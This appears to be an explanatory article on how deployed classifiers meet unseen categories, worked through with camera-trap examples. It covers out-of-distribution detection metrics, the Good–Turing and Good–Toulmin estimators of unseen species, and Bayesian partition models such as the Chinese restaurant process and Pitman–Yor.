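# Predicting novel categories and detecting out-of-distribution inputs in deployed learning systems

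## What makes an input new to a trained system?

Novelty prediction and out-of-distribution detection both concern systems that learn from examples and then encounter something the examples did not contain. A classifier, for instance, learns from labelled data to sort inputs into categories, or classes. Its designers usually assume that every later input will belong to one of these classes, but outside the laboratory that assumption often fails. Statisticians have asked how likely the next case is to belong to a new category, one with no example in the data so far. Machine-learning researchers have mostly asked how to recognise an unfamiliar input once it arrives.

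A hypothetical classifier of African mammals is trained on pictures from camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Someone gives it a photograph of a jaguar from Brazil. The training data contain thousands of leopards but no jaguars, which are native only to the Americas. Both cats have yellowish coats with rosettes, so the classifier returns "leopard", quite possibly with a probability above 90%.

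Real systems make the same mistake. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that labels camera-trap recordings from African tropical forests. The original version had 35 classes, which did not include goat. The researchers used it as a primate alarm on 146 videos from the edge of a Ugandan national park, where primates raid crops. Goats appeared in 50 of the videos, and the tool raised 11 false alarms. An expanded version with 64 classes, including goat, raised none, but it missed five primate visits, compared with three for the original. Adding the goat class depended on someone already knowing that goats could appear in the videos.

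### From picture to probability

A neural network reaches its answer in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which serve as an internal description of the picture. A last layer computes from the features one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ of the n known classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

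Suppose there are three classes and the jaguar picture produces logits of 5 for leopard, 2 for lion and 0 for zebra. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. These must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

The formula also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 1, −2 and −4 but leaves the three probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture with low scores for every class can therefore be labelled "leopard" as confidently as a picture with a high leopard score. Even a probability of one third for each class does not show that the picture is of something else, because a blurred picture of a known animal can produce the same output.

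The trouble may start earlier, in the features, because training rewards a network only for telling its training classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has the features that separate cats from dogs. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its features for pictures of dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

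Some deployed systems apply further rules to the softmax output. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters its predictions by the country where the camera stood and falls back on a genus, family or still coarser label when it is uncertain. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, ran it on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It named a species in 57% of them and was right in 93.6% of those cases; in another 31.7% of the pictures it gave a correct but coarse label such as "mammal". For the jaguar, "cat family" would be a good answer, but the system falls back only when it is uncertain, and it may not be uncertain about the jaguar. A country filter would not supply the missing class either, although it does exclude species that are absent from the country. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that a European classifier labelled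 two difficult British pictures as a raccoon and a chamois, neither of which is found in Britain.

### Three ways of being new

An input can be new because its category is rare. Suppose a reserve's cameras record no aardvarks for a year, then photograph one in the thirteenth month. The cameras, habitat and animal population have not changed; the first year's sample was too small to include an aardvark. Wildlife data have many such gaps, because a few species supply most of the pictures and many others supply only a handful each. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) tests species with fewer than ten pictures per time interval separately, to find out whether models recognise animals that were barely or never in their training data. The difference between a rare category and a new one is a matter of degree. In the evaluation by Magaldi and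 colleagues, the honey badger and the potto, a small nocturnal primate, were among the classes with the worst scores, and the researchers connect such results with scarce training pictures.

The jaguar, by contrast, comes from a different source, a Brazilian forest, and belongs to a category that the African source could never have supplied. This is usually called semantic shift. Adding a million African pictures would make the aardvark less likely to be missing, but none would show a jaguar or help predict how soon one might appear. The goats at the park edge are a similar case, because the tool was designed for cameras in closed forest interiors and people then moved the cameras.

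In covariate shift, the category is known but its appearance has changed. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of infrared pictures taken at night and shown to a model trained on daylight photographs. The pictures look very different from the training data, but a leopard in infrared is still a leopard, and rejecting it would be an error. A new camera site can have a similar effect. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) observed that no previous work on classifying camera-trap pictures, including a study with 94.9% accuracy, had reported results at unseen locations. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) listed two separate failures of such classifiers: they did not generalise to new cameras or regions, and they could not recognise species outside their training.

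How much a covariate shift reduces accuracy depends on the system as well as on the pictures. In the test by Fergus, all the species were known or closely related to known species, but the pictures came from sites that had supplied no training data. A two-stage system, which first finds the animal and then names it, reached 90.1% accuracy. Two single-stage systems trained on the same regional data reached 55.6% and 54.7%, largely because they found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures.

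Exchangeability, a concept from probability theory, separates the aardvark from the other cases. Data are exchangeable when their joint probability does not depend on their order. If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, the probability of red then blue is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and the probability of blue then red is 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, since the first changes the odds for the second. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution.

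If last year's pictures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, the past pictures are evidence about the next. The Good–Turing estimator relies on this to estimate the probability of a new category from counts of past ones. African pictures followed by Brazilian ones are not exchangeable, because the jaguars all come after the switch. Even within one reserve, a camera may take ten frames of the same elephant in a row, so whole sites or sequences can be closer to exchangeable than single frames are. Fergus resampled whole camera sites where he could when computing margins of error, because pictures from one camera are not independent.

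### The names of the research fields

At least four research fields study this question, and they developed largely separately, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) criticizes. The table follows the scheme in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

| Field | What counts as new | Must the system also sort familiar inputs? | Typical test |
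|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A departure from one defined "normal", in appearance or in kind | No | Defective products among sound ones |
| Novelty detection | A category absent from training | No | Handwritten digits, six taught and four held back |
| Open-set recognition | A category absent from training | Yes | The same digits, with accuracy on the taught six also measured |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually a category absent from training, sometimes a changed appearance | Yes | Photographs of objects against house numbers from another dataset |

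Outlier detection, the scheme's fifth member, has no separate training stage because it looks for odd items in a dataset that is already complete.

Researchers disagree about whether open-set recognition and OOD detection are separate problems. Yang and colleagues hold that they are the same problem with different benchmarking practices. In a later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) go further and say that the boundary between the two has effectively disappeared. Huo and colleagues maintain that the two differ, citing their example of the infrared leopard. Much of this dispute is about the word "distribution". If it refers to categories, the infrared leopard is in-distribution and the disagreement mostly disappears. But if it refers to appearance, an OOD detector should flag an image that an open-set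 classifier should accept.

The camera-trap study by Fergus uses "out-of-distribution" to mean known animals at new sites, which is covariate shift. "Open-set" classification normally means that the true category may be one the system was not trained on, a possibility that closed-set classification rules out. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* uses "open-set" to mean only that the list of candidate species grows to 1,096. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly can be a rare point from the training distribution, with no shift.

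The formal definitions also differ. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the input X that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of each category Y given the input, unchanged. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the frequencies of the categories. That alone would include a season with three times as many zebras, so they add that OOD inputs must share no labels with the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), which would also include zoologists splitting one species into two. The jaguar satisfies both definitions, but a result proved under one need not hold under the other.

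A model such as CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions, may have been trained on many pictures of jaguars. Miyai and colleagues therefore call an input to such a model out-of-distribution (OOD) when it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, whatever the model was trained on.

### Measuring whether a detector works

A detector scores each input for familiarity and flags it when the score falls below a threshold. The task is harder for near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, than for far OOD inputs, which do not. For the African classifier, a jaguar is near and an aeroplane is far. Nearness depends on what the system has learned. Huo and colleagues tested nine detectors on largely the same unknown African species, using one network trained on other African animals and another trained on Swedish ones. The best result was better with the Swedish network, as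 one would expect, but the order was reversed for the simplest detector, which uses the highest softmax probability as its score.

Two numbers summarise a detector's performance. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

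| Picture | Category taught? | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | Yes | 0.98 |
| Zebra | Yes | 0.95 |
| Elephant | Yes | 0.91 |
| Jaguar | No | 0.88 |
| Lion | Yes | 0.84 |
| Hyena | Yes | 0.77 |
| Capybara | No | 0.61 |
| Leopard, infrared | Yes | 0.52 |
| Tapir | No | 0.40 |
| Aeroplane | No | 0.23 |

Six familiar and four unfamiliar pictures make 24 pairs. Three familiar pictures score above the jaguar, five above the capybara, and all six above the tapir and the aeroplane. So 20 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, an AUROC of 83%. For FPR@95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the six familiar pictures, which means all six, so it has to drop to 0.52. The jaguar and the capybara then also pass. They are two of the four unfamiliar pictures, so FPR@95 is 50%.

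If we treat covariate shift as OOD, the infrared leopard counts as unfamiliar. Then 23 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC rises to 92%. The threshold can stay at 0.77, where the jaguar is the only unfamiliar input accepted as familiar, and FPR@95 falls to 20%. The detector and its scores are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in definition.

AUROC and the false-positive rate at the 95% threshold can also rank detectors differently. On the African data of Huo and colleagues, PostMax had the highest AUROC (94.2%, against 93.5% for ViM), but ViM had the lower false-positive rate (14.4%, against 18.3% for PostMax).

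Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but anyone who has to act on a warning needs to know how common they are. If the invented detector, with its FPR@95 of 50%, screens 10,000 pictures of which ten are unfamiliar, it flags five of the ten along with about 500 familiar pictures, so roughly one warning in a hundred is right. If 1,000 of the pictures are unfamiliar, slightly more than half of the same detector's warnings are right at the same threshold. Judging a warning therefore requires separate estimates of how probable a new category is before anyone has seen the input and of what the input itself adds.

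## How likely is the next case to belong to a category never seen before?

Suppose a camera in the African reserve has taken 20 photographs: ten of zebras, five of elephants, two of hyenas, and one each of a leopard, a lion and a porcupine. The simplest way to predict the next photograph is to treat each species' share of the sample as its probability. Zebras get 50%, elephants 25%, hyenas 10%, and the other three species 5% each. The shares add up to 100%, so any new species gets a probability of zero.

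If that zero is wrong, some of the other probabilities must be too high, and the error is worst for rare species. Lee and Böhme (2024) give the size of this error in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. If a species with true probability p appears at all among n photographs, its average share of them is p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). For a species with a true probability of 1% and a sample of 20 photographs, that share is 5.5%.

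The simple method leaves out the missing mass, which is the total probability of all categories not yet observed. If aardvarks, civets and pangolins are the only species the camera has not yet photographed, and they make up 4%, 3% and 2% of its photographs in the long run, the missing mass is 9%. It depends on both the reserve and the sample, and it falls whenever the camera photographs a new species.

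Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century remedy was to add one to the count of every category, including those with no observations. This requires knowing how many categories exist. If the reserve has ten species, the four unseen ones together get a probability of 4/30, or 13%. If it has 100, the 94 unseen ones get 94/120, or 78%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) adds that such estimators perform poorly when there are many categories relative to observations.

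### Leaving out one photograph at a time

The Good–Turing estimator does not require the number of categories. Its estimate is the fraction of the 20 photographs whose species does not appear among the other 19. Removing one zebra leaves nine, and removing one hyena leaves one, so neither photograph counts as new. The leopard, the lion and the porcupine each appear only once, so each would be a new species to someone who had seen only the other 19 photographs. The estimate is therefore 3/20 = 0.15.

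An observation's category is absent from the rest of the sample exactly when it appears only once in the whole sample. The estimated probability that the next case belongs to a new category is therefore the number of these categories, called singletons, divided by the sample size.

This works because, under exchangeability, the 21st photograph is as likely as any of the first 20 to be the only one of its species among the 21. The probability that it shows a new species therefore equals the expected share of singletons in a sample of 21. We have only 20 photographs, so the estimator uses the share of singletons among those.

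The substitution introduces a small bias. For a species with probability p, the chance that a particular photograph shows it and the other n − 1 do not is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summed over all species, this gives the average value of the estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that this sum is also the average missing mass after n − 1 photographs. So the estimate is right on average for a sample of n − 1 photographs and slightly too high for the actual sample of n. The excess equals the average total probability of the species seen exactly once, divided by n, so it is at most 1/n, or 0.05 for 20 photographs. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) credits the 1/n bound to David McAllester and Robert Schapire.

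The same reasoning gives estimates for the species already seen. Together, the species with k photographs each have a probability of about (k + 1)/n times the number of species with k + 1 photographs. For the leopard, lion and porcupine, the combined estimate is 2 × 1/20 = 0.10, less than their raw share of 0.15. For the hyenas, the estimate is zero because no species has exactly three photographs. That is wrong, so practical versions smooth the counts before applying the formula.

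Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (Favaro and Naulet, 2023, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*). According to Painsky, they were trying to break the Enigma cipher. Good published the method in 1953, in a paper on species frequencies. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) cites a later article in whose title Good credits Turing with anticipating empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior from the data, in the work on the naval Enigma.

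### How far the estimate can be off

An estimator with little bias can still be far off on a single sample. If the camera had photographed a second lion instead of the leopard, the porcupine would have been the only singleton, and the estimate would have been 0.05 rather than 0.15.

McAllester and Schapire showed in 2000 that, with high probability, the error is at most on the order of 1/√n, whatever the distribution of the categories, so halving this bound takes four times as many photographs. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) obtain an equivalent rate from a more general result that leaving out one observation works for any event that rarely changes when one sample point is removed. Their average squared error is on the order of 1/n.

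Such bounds help little with small samples. For n = 20, 1/√n is 0.22, which is larger than the estimate. Favaro and Naulet give a confidence interval that requires no assumption about the distribution, but for the 20 photographs it runs from 0 to 1 at 95% confidence. They describe their constants as slightly too pessimistic, but the sample is also small.

The estimate also covers all unseen species together, whereas Painsky studies how probable any single unseen category could be. In 2006 New Zealand's health ministry reported 58 new cancer cases among Māori women under 30, covering 37 of the 75 cancer types it distinguished. If a type chosen in advance is absent from n cases, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its probability at 95% confidence, which is about 5% here. A limit that holds for all the absent types at once has to be higher, and Painsky derives one that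 does not grow with the number of types.

A more common problem is that camera traps take bursts of frames, which are not exchangeable. With three frames per burst, hardly any species will have exactly one photograph, so the estimate drops towards zero even though the reserve may have many species left to discover. Counting visits instead of frames avoids this. Suppose the ten zebra photographs all came from one herd walking past, while every other photograph was a separate visit. The sample then has 11 visits and four singletons, including zebra, and the estimate for the next visit is 4/11, or 36%.

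### Why no estimator works for every distribution

An error of 0.001 is large if the missing mass is itself 0.001. In a million photographs, the expected number showing new species would then be 1,000, but an estimate of 0.002 would predict 2,000. The absolute error is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.001, while the relative error divides that difference by the true value, which gives 100%.

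Favaro and Naulet explain why absolute error is too weak a test. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as a sample grows, so the absolute error of an estimator that always returns zero shrinks towards zero too, even though its relative error stays at 100%.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can learn the missing mass in relative error for every possible distribution. Their proof uses a population in which the rarer species come in pairs, each with half the probability of the pair before it. Within a pair, one species has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, in an unknown order. Suppose a sample contains every species up to the first member of some pair, and none after that. The missing mass then consists of the second member of that pair and all later pairs. The later pairs together are as probable as that pair, so the missing mass is either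 1.25 or 1.75 times that pair's probability. Since the same sample can arise in both cases, any estimator gives the same answer in both, and that answer cannot be close to the truth in both.

Such samples occur with a probability that does not vanish at a sequence of ever larger sample sizes. However, Mossel and Ohannessian prove only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, though they did not try to find the best constants. Favaro and Naulet prove that for any sample size of at least two, any estimator and any tolerance below 100%, some distribution makes the relative error exceed the tolerance with a probability as close to one as desired. That distribution may differ for each sample size, whereas Mossel and Ohannessian found a single distribution on which the estimator fails at ever larger sample sizes.

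We can avoid this problem by assuming something about the tail, meaning how quickly the probabilities fall from common to rare categories. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) considers regularly varying tails, in which the probability of the j-th most common category falls roughly as j^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the hundredth category is about a quarter as probable as the fiftieth. In a geometric tail where each category is half as probable as the one before, the hundredth would be less than a quadrillionth as probable as the fiftieth.

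The Good–Turing estimator is consistent for regularly varying tails, which means that its relative error goes to zero as the sample grows. These tails always contain many rare categories, and the number of singletons grows roughly as n^α. That number fluctuates by about its square root, so the relative error shrinks as n^(−α/2). In the geometric case, the average number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample becomes, so the relative error does not go to zero.

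Ayed and colleagues prove that this rate holds for Good–Turing, apart from slowly changing factors, and that no estimator can beat it on all power laws. At α = 0.5, this means that halving the relative error takes 16 times as many photographs. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also gives conditions for consistency, and Mossel and Ohannessian cite it as showing that some lighter tails suffice if they are heavier than geometric.

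Consistency does not determine how large a sample must be. Favaro and Naulet show that regular variation alone gives no error bound that holds for all regularly varying distributions, and they need a stronger condition on the tail to obtain one. A reserve has a finite number of mammal species, so a power law can only be an approximation there. The power law also covers species that the camera has not yet photographed, and the existing counts can support that part only by extrapolation. Bayesian partition models build a similar assumption about unseen species into their prior.

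### How many new categories will a further sample bring?

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. On his return he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second expedition might find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, points out that the missing mass is the special case in which the second expedition catches a single butterfly. Asking how many species exist in total corresponds to a second expedition that never ends.

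Good and George Toulmin published an answer to Corbet's question in 1956. Let Φₖ be the number of categories seen exactly k times, and let the further sample be t times as large as the first. The expected number of new categories is then approximately

U = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

To derive this, suppose we expect to photograph a species λ times in the first sample. If its visits are independent, the chance of missing it in the first sample and finding it in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). The second factor expands to tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − … Multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives tᵏ times the chance of seeing the species exactly k times in the first sample, with alternating signs. Summing these chances over all species gives the expected values of Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, which we can estimate with the observed counts.

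The camera-trap sample has Φ₁ = 3, Φ₂ = 1, Φ₅ = 1 and Φ₁₀ = 1. For another 20 photographs, t = 1 and the estimate is 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 new species. For another 40, t = 2 and the estimate is 6 − 4 + 32 − 1,024 = −990.

The absurd result comes from the zebras, which appear ten times and so contribute a term of −2¹⁰. One zebra more or less would have changed the estimate by thousands. The powers of t stay small for t up to 1. Above 1, they grow quickly with k, and they multiply the counts of the most common species, which carry almost no information about the unseen ones. The estimator remains approximately right on average, but *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that its variance rises rapidly once the second sample is as large as the first.

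In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) give smoothed estimators that work for further samples up to about log n times as large as the first, and prove that no method can extend this range for all distributions. The smoothing cuts the series off at a random point and averages over the possible cut-offs, which gives later terms less weight or none. With the weights that Eriksson lists as the best known, the estimate for 40 more photographs uses only the singletons, at half weight, and comes to 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 new species.

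For still longer horizons, Eriksson assumes a power-law tail and estimates α as the number of singletons divided by the number of observed species. Corbet had already noticed that this ratio seemed constant over time. In the camera-trap sample the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5, and the predicted number of new species is 6 × ((1 + t)^0.5 − 1).

| Further photographs | Good–Toulmin | Smoothed Good–Toulmin | Power law, α = 0.5 |
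|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | not needed | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.3 | not needed | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | not needed | 2.5 |
| 30 | −48 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 40 | −990 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The methods agree closely for short horizons and then drift apart, because the last column depends on an assumption that 20 photographs cannot test.

The old formula is hard to improve for t up to 1, where Eriksson proves that its worst-case squared error is at most 1 + t times the best achievable, and so at most double. He also provides prediction intervals with a theoretical justification, which had been missing. For somewhat larger t, he proposes a new estimator with much better worst-case guarantees than the smoothed one. Many of his results also cover data that arrive in groups, such as all the butterflies of one day. These results require independence between days but not between butterflies from the same day.

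### What recent estimators add

Lee and Böhme start from an exact formula for the average missing mass. Its first term is the Good–Turing estimate, and the later terms are corrections with alternating signs. For the camera-trap sample, the full series gives 0.145 instead of 0.150. Including the corrections almost removes the bias, but in their simulations the total error stayed about the same because most of it came from chance variation.

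They then used the fact that the same average can be written in many equivalent ways, each of which suggests a different estimator. A genetic algorithm searches among these for the one with the smallest expected squared error on the sample in hand. Calculating that error requires an estimate of the true distribution, which comes partly from the Good–Turing estimator that the method is meant to improve on.

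Lee and Böhme tested the algorithm on six types of distribution with 200 categories each. For each type they drew ten samples and ran the search ten times on each sample. On average, the resulting estimators' squared error was 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 observations, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. A squared error 80% as large means the typical error is only about 11% smaller. On the most skewed distribution, with 100 observations, the new estimators did slightly worse than Good–Turing on average (103% of its squared error). An estimator evolved for that distribution did badly on a uniform one. Finding an estimator took about seven minutes.

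These figures measure the distance from the average missing mass over many samples. The missing mass also varies from sample to sample, and someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know its value for the sample they have.

Because the Good–Turing estimate is unstable in small samples, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, pull it towards 0.5, and pull harder when singletons make up more of the observed probability. In one example, an open-weight language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times, and its answers had six different meanings, with counts of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Good–Turing gives 3/15 = 0.200, and the corrected estimate is 0.204. The researchers took the true value to be 0.210 by assuming that there were 21 further meanings with a probability of 1% each.

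With the settings Vipulanandan and colleagues used throughout, the correction is always about this small. It could raise the camera-trap estimate from 0.150 to 0.156 at most. They ran 360 experiments on artificial distributions, Shakespeare's works and Google's word counts, with 3,000 trials per configuration, and scored each method by its average error plus a penalty for variability. The results are better evidence for the 1953 Good–Turing formula than for the correction. On the artificial distributions, their estimator of the missing mass clearly beat smoothed and Bayesian alternatives but only matched plain Good–Turing, which sometimes did better when a few categories dominated.

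### What the counts leave out

All these estimators use only how often each category has occurred, so what an input looks like does not affect them. The estimate of 0.15 applies to the twenty-first photograph before anyone has seen it, and it stays the same even if the photograph shows an animal with a long snout and rabbit-like ears.

Two extensions use a little more information. Feldman and colleagues restrict the Good–Turing estimate to one region of the possible inputs by counting only the singletons inside it. Suppose the camera took eight of the 20 photographs at night, including the only ones of the leopard and the porcupine. The probability that the next photograph is taken at night and shows a new species is then about 2/20. Dividing this by the share of photographs taken at night, 8/20, gives a probability of about 25% that a night photograph shows a new species, compared with 1/12,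 or 8%, for a day photograph.

This is safe if the analyst chose the region before looking at the sample. Drawing the region around the three singletons afterwards will give a misleading answer. Feldman and colleagues show that the estimate is still accurate for regions chosen afterwards if the set of candidate regions is simple enough, or if the choice reveals little about the sample.

The other extension replaces categories with distances. In *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022), an input counts as new when it lies farther than a chosen distance from everything in the sample. The estimated probability that the next input is new again comes from leaving out one observation at a time, and equals the share of observations with no other observation within that distance. With a suitable measure of distance between pictures, this method would not require species labels.

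Both extensions still estimate how often new inputs will occur and assume that future inputs come from the same source. If someone moved the camera to Brazil after the twentieth photograph, the formula would still give 0.15, although almost every later photograph would show a new species.

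## How do Bayesian partition models assign a probability to a new category?

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which sets out probabilities before any data arrive, and updates it with each observation. Nobody can assign a prior probability to a species they have never heard of, but they can assign probabilities to the ways in which observations divide into unnamed groups, as Zabell (1992) explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable*.

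Suppose a camera photographs a zebra, an elephant and another zebra. If we ignore the animals' names, the first and third photographs form one group and the second forms another. Someone who had never heard of zebras could have assigned a probability to that grouping in advance. A partition model assigns such a probability to every possible grouping of any number of photographs, with no fixed limit on the number of groups.

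### Adding one photograph at a time

The best-known partition model is the Chinese restaurant process. According to Navarro and Perfors, in *The Chinese restaurant process*, the name refers to restaurants in San Francisco that seemed to have limitless seating. Each customer stands for an observation and each table for a category. A new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty table with a probability proportional to a fixed number θ, the strength. After n observations, the probabilities are

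new category: θ / (θ + n)

existing category with nₖ observations: nₖ / (θ + n)

The first photograph always starts a group. With θ = 1, the second starts another with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The camera-trap sample had 20 photographs: ten zebras, five elephants, two hyenas, and one each of a leopard, a lion and a porcupine. The strength θ has the same effect as adding θ imaginary photographs of unseen species to the 20 real ones. With θ = 1, the next photograph therefore shows a new species with probability 1/21, or 0.048, which is about a third of the Good–Turing estimate of 0.15.

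Although the rule takes the photographs in sequence, their order makes no difference to the probability of the final grouping. Here are three zebras and two elephants in two different orders, with θ = 1:

zebra, zebra, zebra, elephant, elephant: 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60

zebra, elephant, zebra, elephant, zebra: 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/60

The denominators depend only on how many photographs came before. Each group contributes the same numerators in any order: θ when it starts, then 1, 2, 3 and so on as it grows. For K groups of sizes n₁, …, n_K, the probability of the grouping is therefore

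θᴷ × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [θ(θ + 1) … (θ + n − 1)]

This is the Ewens sampling formula. It depends on the partition only through the number of groups and their sizes, so the partition is exchangeable, as Rao (2015) points out in *Dirichlet process mixtures and nonparametric Bayesian approaches to clustering*.

### Where the rule comes from

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a version of this rule in 1838 but did not justify it. Zabell restates it with an urn that starts with only a black ball of weight θ. Each drawn ball goes back into the urn, along with a ball of a new colour if it was black or another of the same colour if it was not. Coloured balls each have weight 1, so after n draws the probability of drawing the black ball is θ/(θ + n). De Morgan's version has θ = 1 and starts with one coloured ball for each species already known.

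The rule is also a limit of Laplace's add-one method, which gave the 94 unseen species on a list of 100 a total probability of 78%. Adding 1/100 to each count instead of 1 reduces that total to 94 × 0.01/21, or about 4.5%. As the list grows and the amount added to each count shrinks in proportion, the total approaches 1/21. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman showed that this limit produces a proper probability model.

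Statisticians reached the same model from another direction. *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (Ferguson, 1973) introduced the Dirichlet process, a prior over probability distributions that is broad enough to cover almost any distribution but still simple to update. If we divide the possible outcomes into any finite number of regions, the probabilities of these regions follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard Bayesian prior for a fixed list of categories. Each observation adds one to the parameter of the region it falls in.

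Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are always discrete, so exact values repeat. Ferguson considered this a disadvantage. In his example, a statistician tests whether measurements between 0 and 1 come from a uniform distribution, with a Dirichlet process as the prior for the alternative. The test rejects uniformity only if two measurements are exactly equal, however unevenly the measurements are spread. The repeats are useful for modeling species, because if each species has a random number as its label, a repeated label means that the species has been seen before.

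Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, connected the two approaches. They studied an urn with a continuous range of colours and proved that the proportions of the colours converge to a limit that follows Ferguson's distribution, and that the draws are independent once the limit is known. The restaurant rule is therefore equivalent to a more familiar model in which the reserve has fixed but unknown proportions of each species, every photograph is an independent draw, and the Dirichlet process is the prior over the proportions. In this model, θ/(θ + n) is the expected missing mass, given the sample.

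### Making variety count

In the restaurant process, the probability of a new category depends only on θ and n. Twenty photographs of 20 different species give 1/21 for the next photograph, and so do 20 photographs of zebras. Navarro and Kemp (2017), in *None of the above*, doubt that this matches what people expect. They turn to three axioms from Zabell's later work, which they apply to exchangeable data:

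1. Every sequence of categories has a positive probability.
2. The probability of an existing category depends only on its own count and the sample size.
3. The probability of a new category depends only on the number of categories seen and the sample size.

These axioms nearly determine the formula. Suppose we change the sample by relabelling one zebra photograph as an elephant, keeping six species and 20 photographs. By the third axiom the probability of a new species stays the same, and by the second so do the probabilities of the other four species. The elephants must therefore gain exactly what the zebras lose. This can hold for every pair of counts only if each extra photograph of a species adds the same amount to its probability. So the probability of a species is a multiple of its count minus a constant, and the new species get whatever is left over. Exchangeability then fixes how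 these amounts change with n. Once at least two categories have appeared, the result is

new category: (θ + Kσ) / (θ + n)

existing category with nₖ observations: (nₖ − σ) / (θ + n)

Here K is the number of categories seen so far. The rule, called the Pitman–Yor model, subtracts a discount σ from each seen category's count and transfers it to the unseen categories. If the number of categories is unlimited, σ must be at least 0 and below 1, and θ must be greater than −σ. Setting σ = 0 gives the Chinese restaurant process.

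| Next photograph | Share of sample | θ = 1, σ = 0 | θ = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 50% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Elephant | 25% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Hyena | 10% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Leopard, lion or porcupine (each) | 5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| New species | 0% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

With σ = 0.5, the probability of a new species is 4/21, four times as high as before. The discount is the same for every species, so it halves the probability of a leopard but lowers that of a zebra by only 5%. That is reasonable, because the raw shares overstate the rarest observed species most. The formula now also gives different probabilities of a new species for the two extreme samples, 11/21 (52%) after 20 different species and 1.5/21 (7%) after 20 zebras.

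### How fast the number of categories grows

Under the restaurant process, the expected number of categories after n observations is θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + … + θ/(θ + n − 1), which grows roughly as θ log n. Under the Pitman–Yor model with a positive discount σ, it grows in proportion to n^σ.

| Photographs | Expected species, θ = 1, σ = 0 | Expected species, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
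| 1,000 | 7.5 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 2,255 |

The camera-trap sample contains six species, which is between the two values in the first row. The gap between the two models' values widens as the sample grows, because doubling the sample size adds about 0.7 species in the middle column but multiplies the number in the last column by about 1.4.

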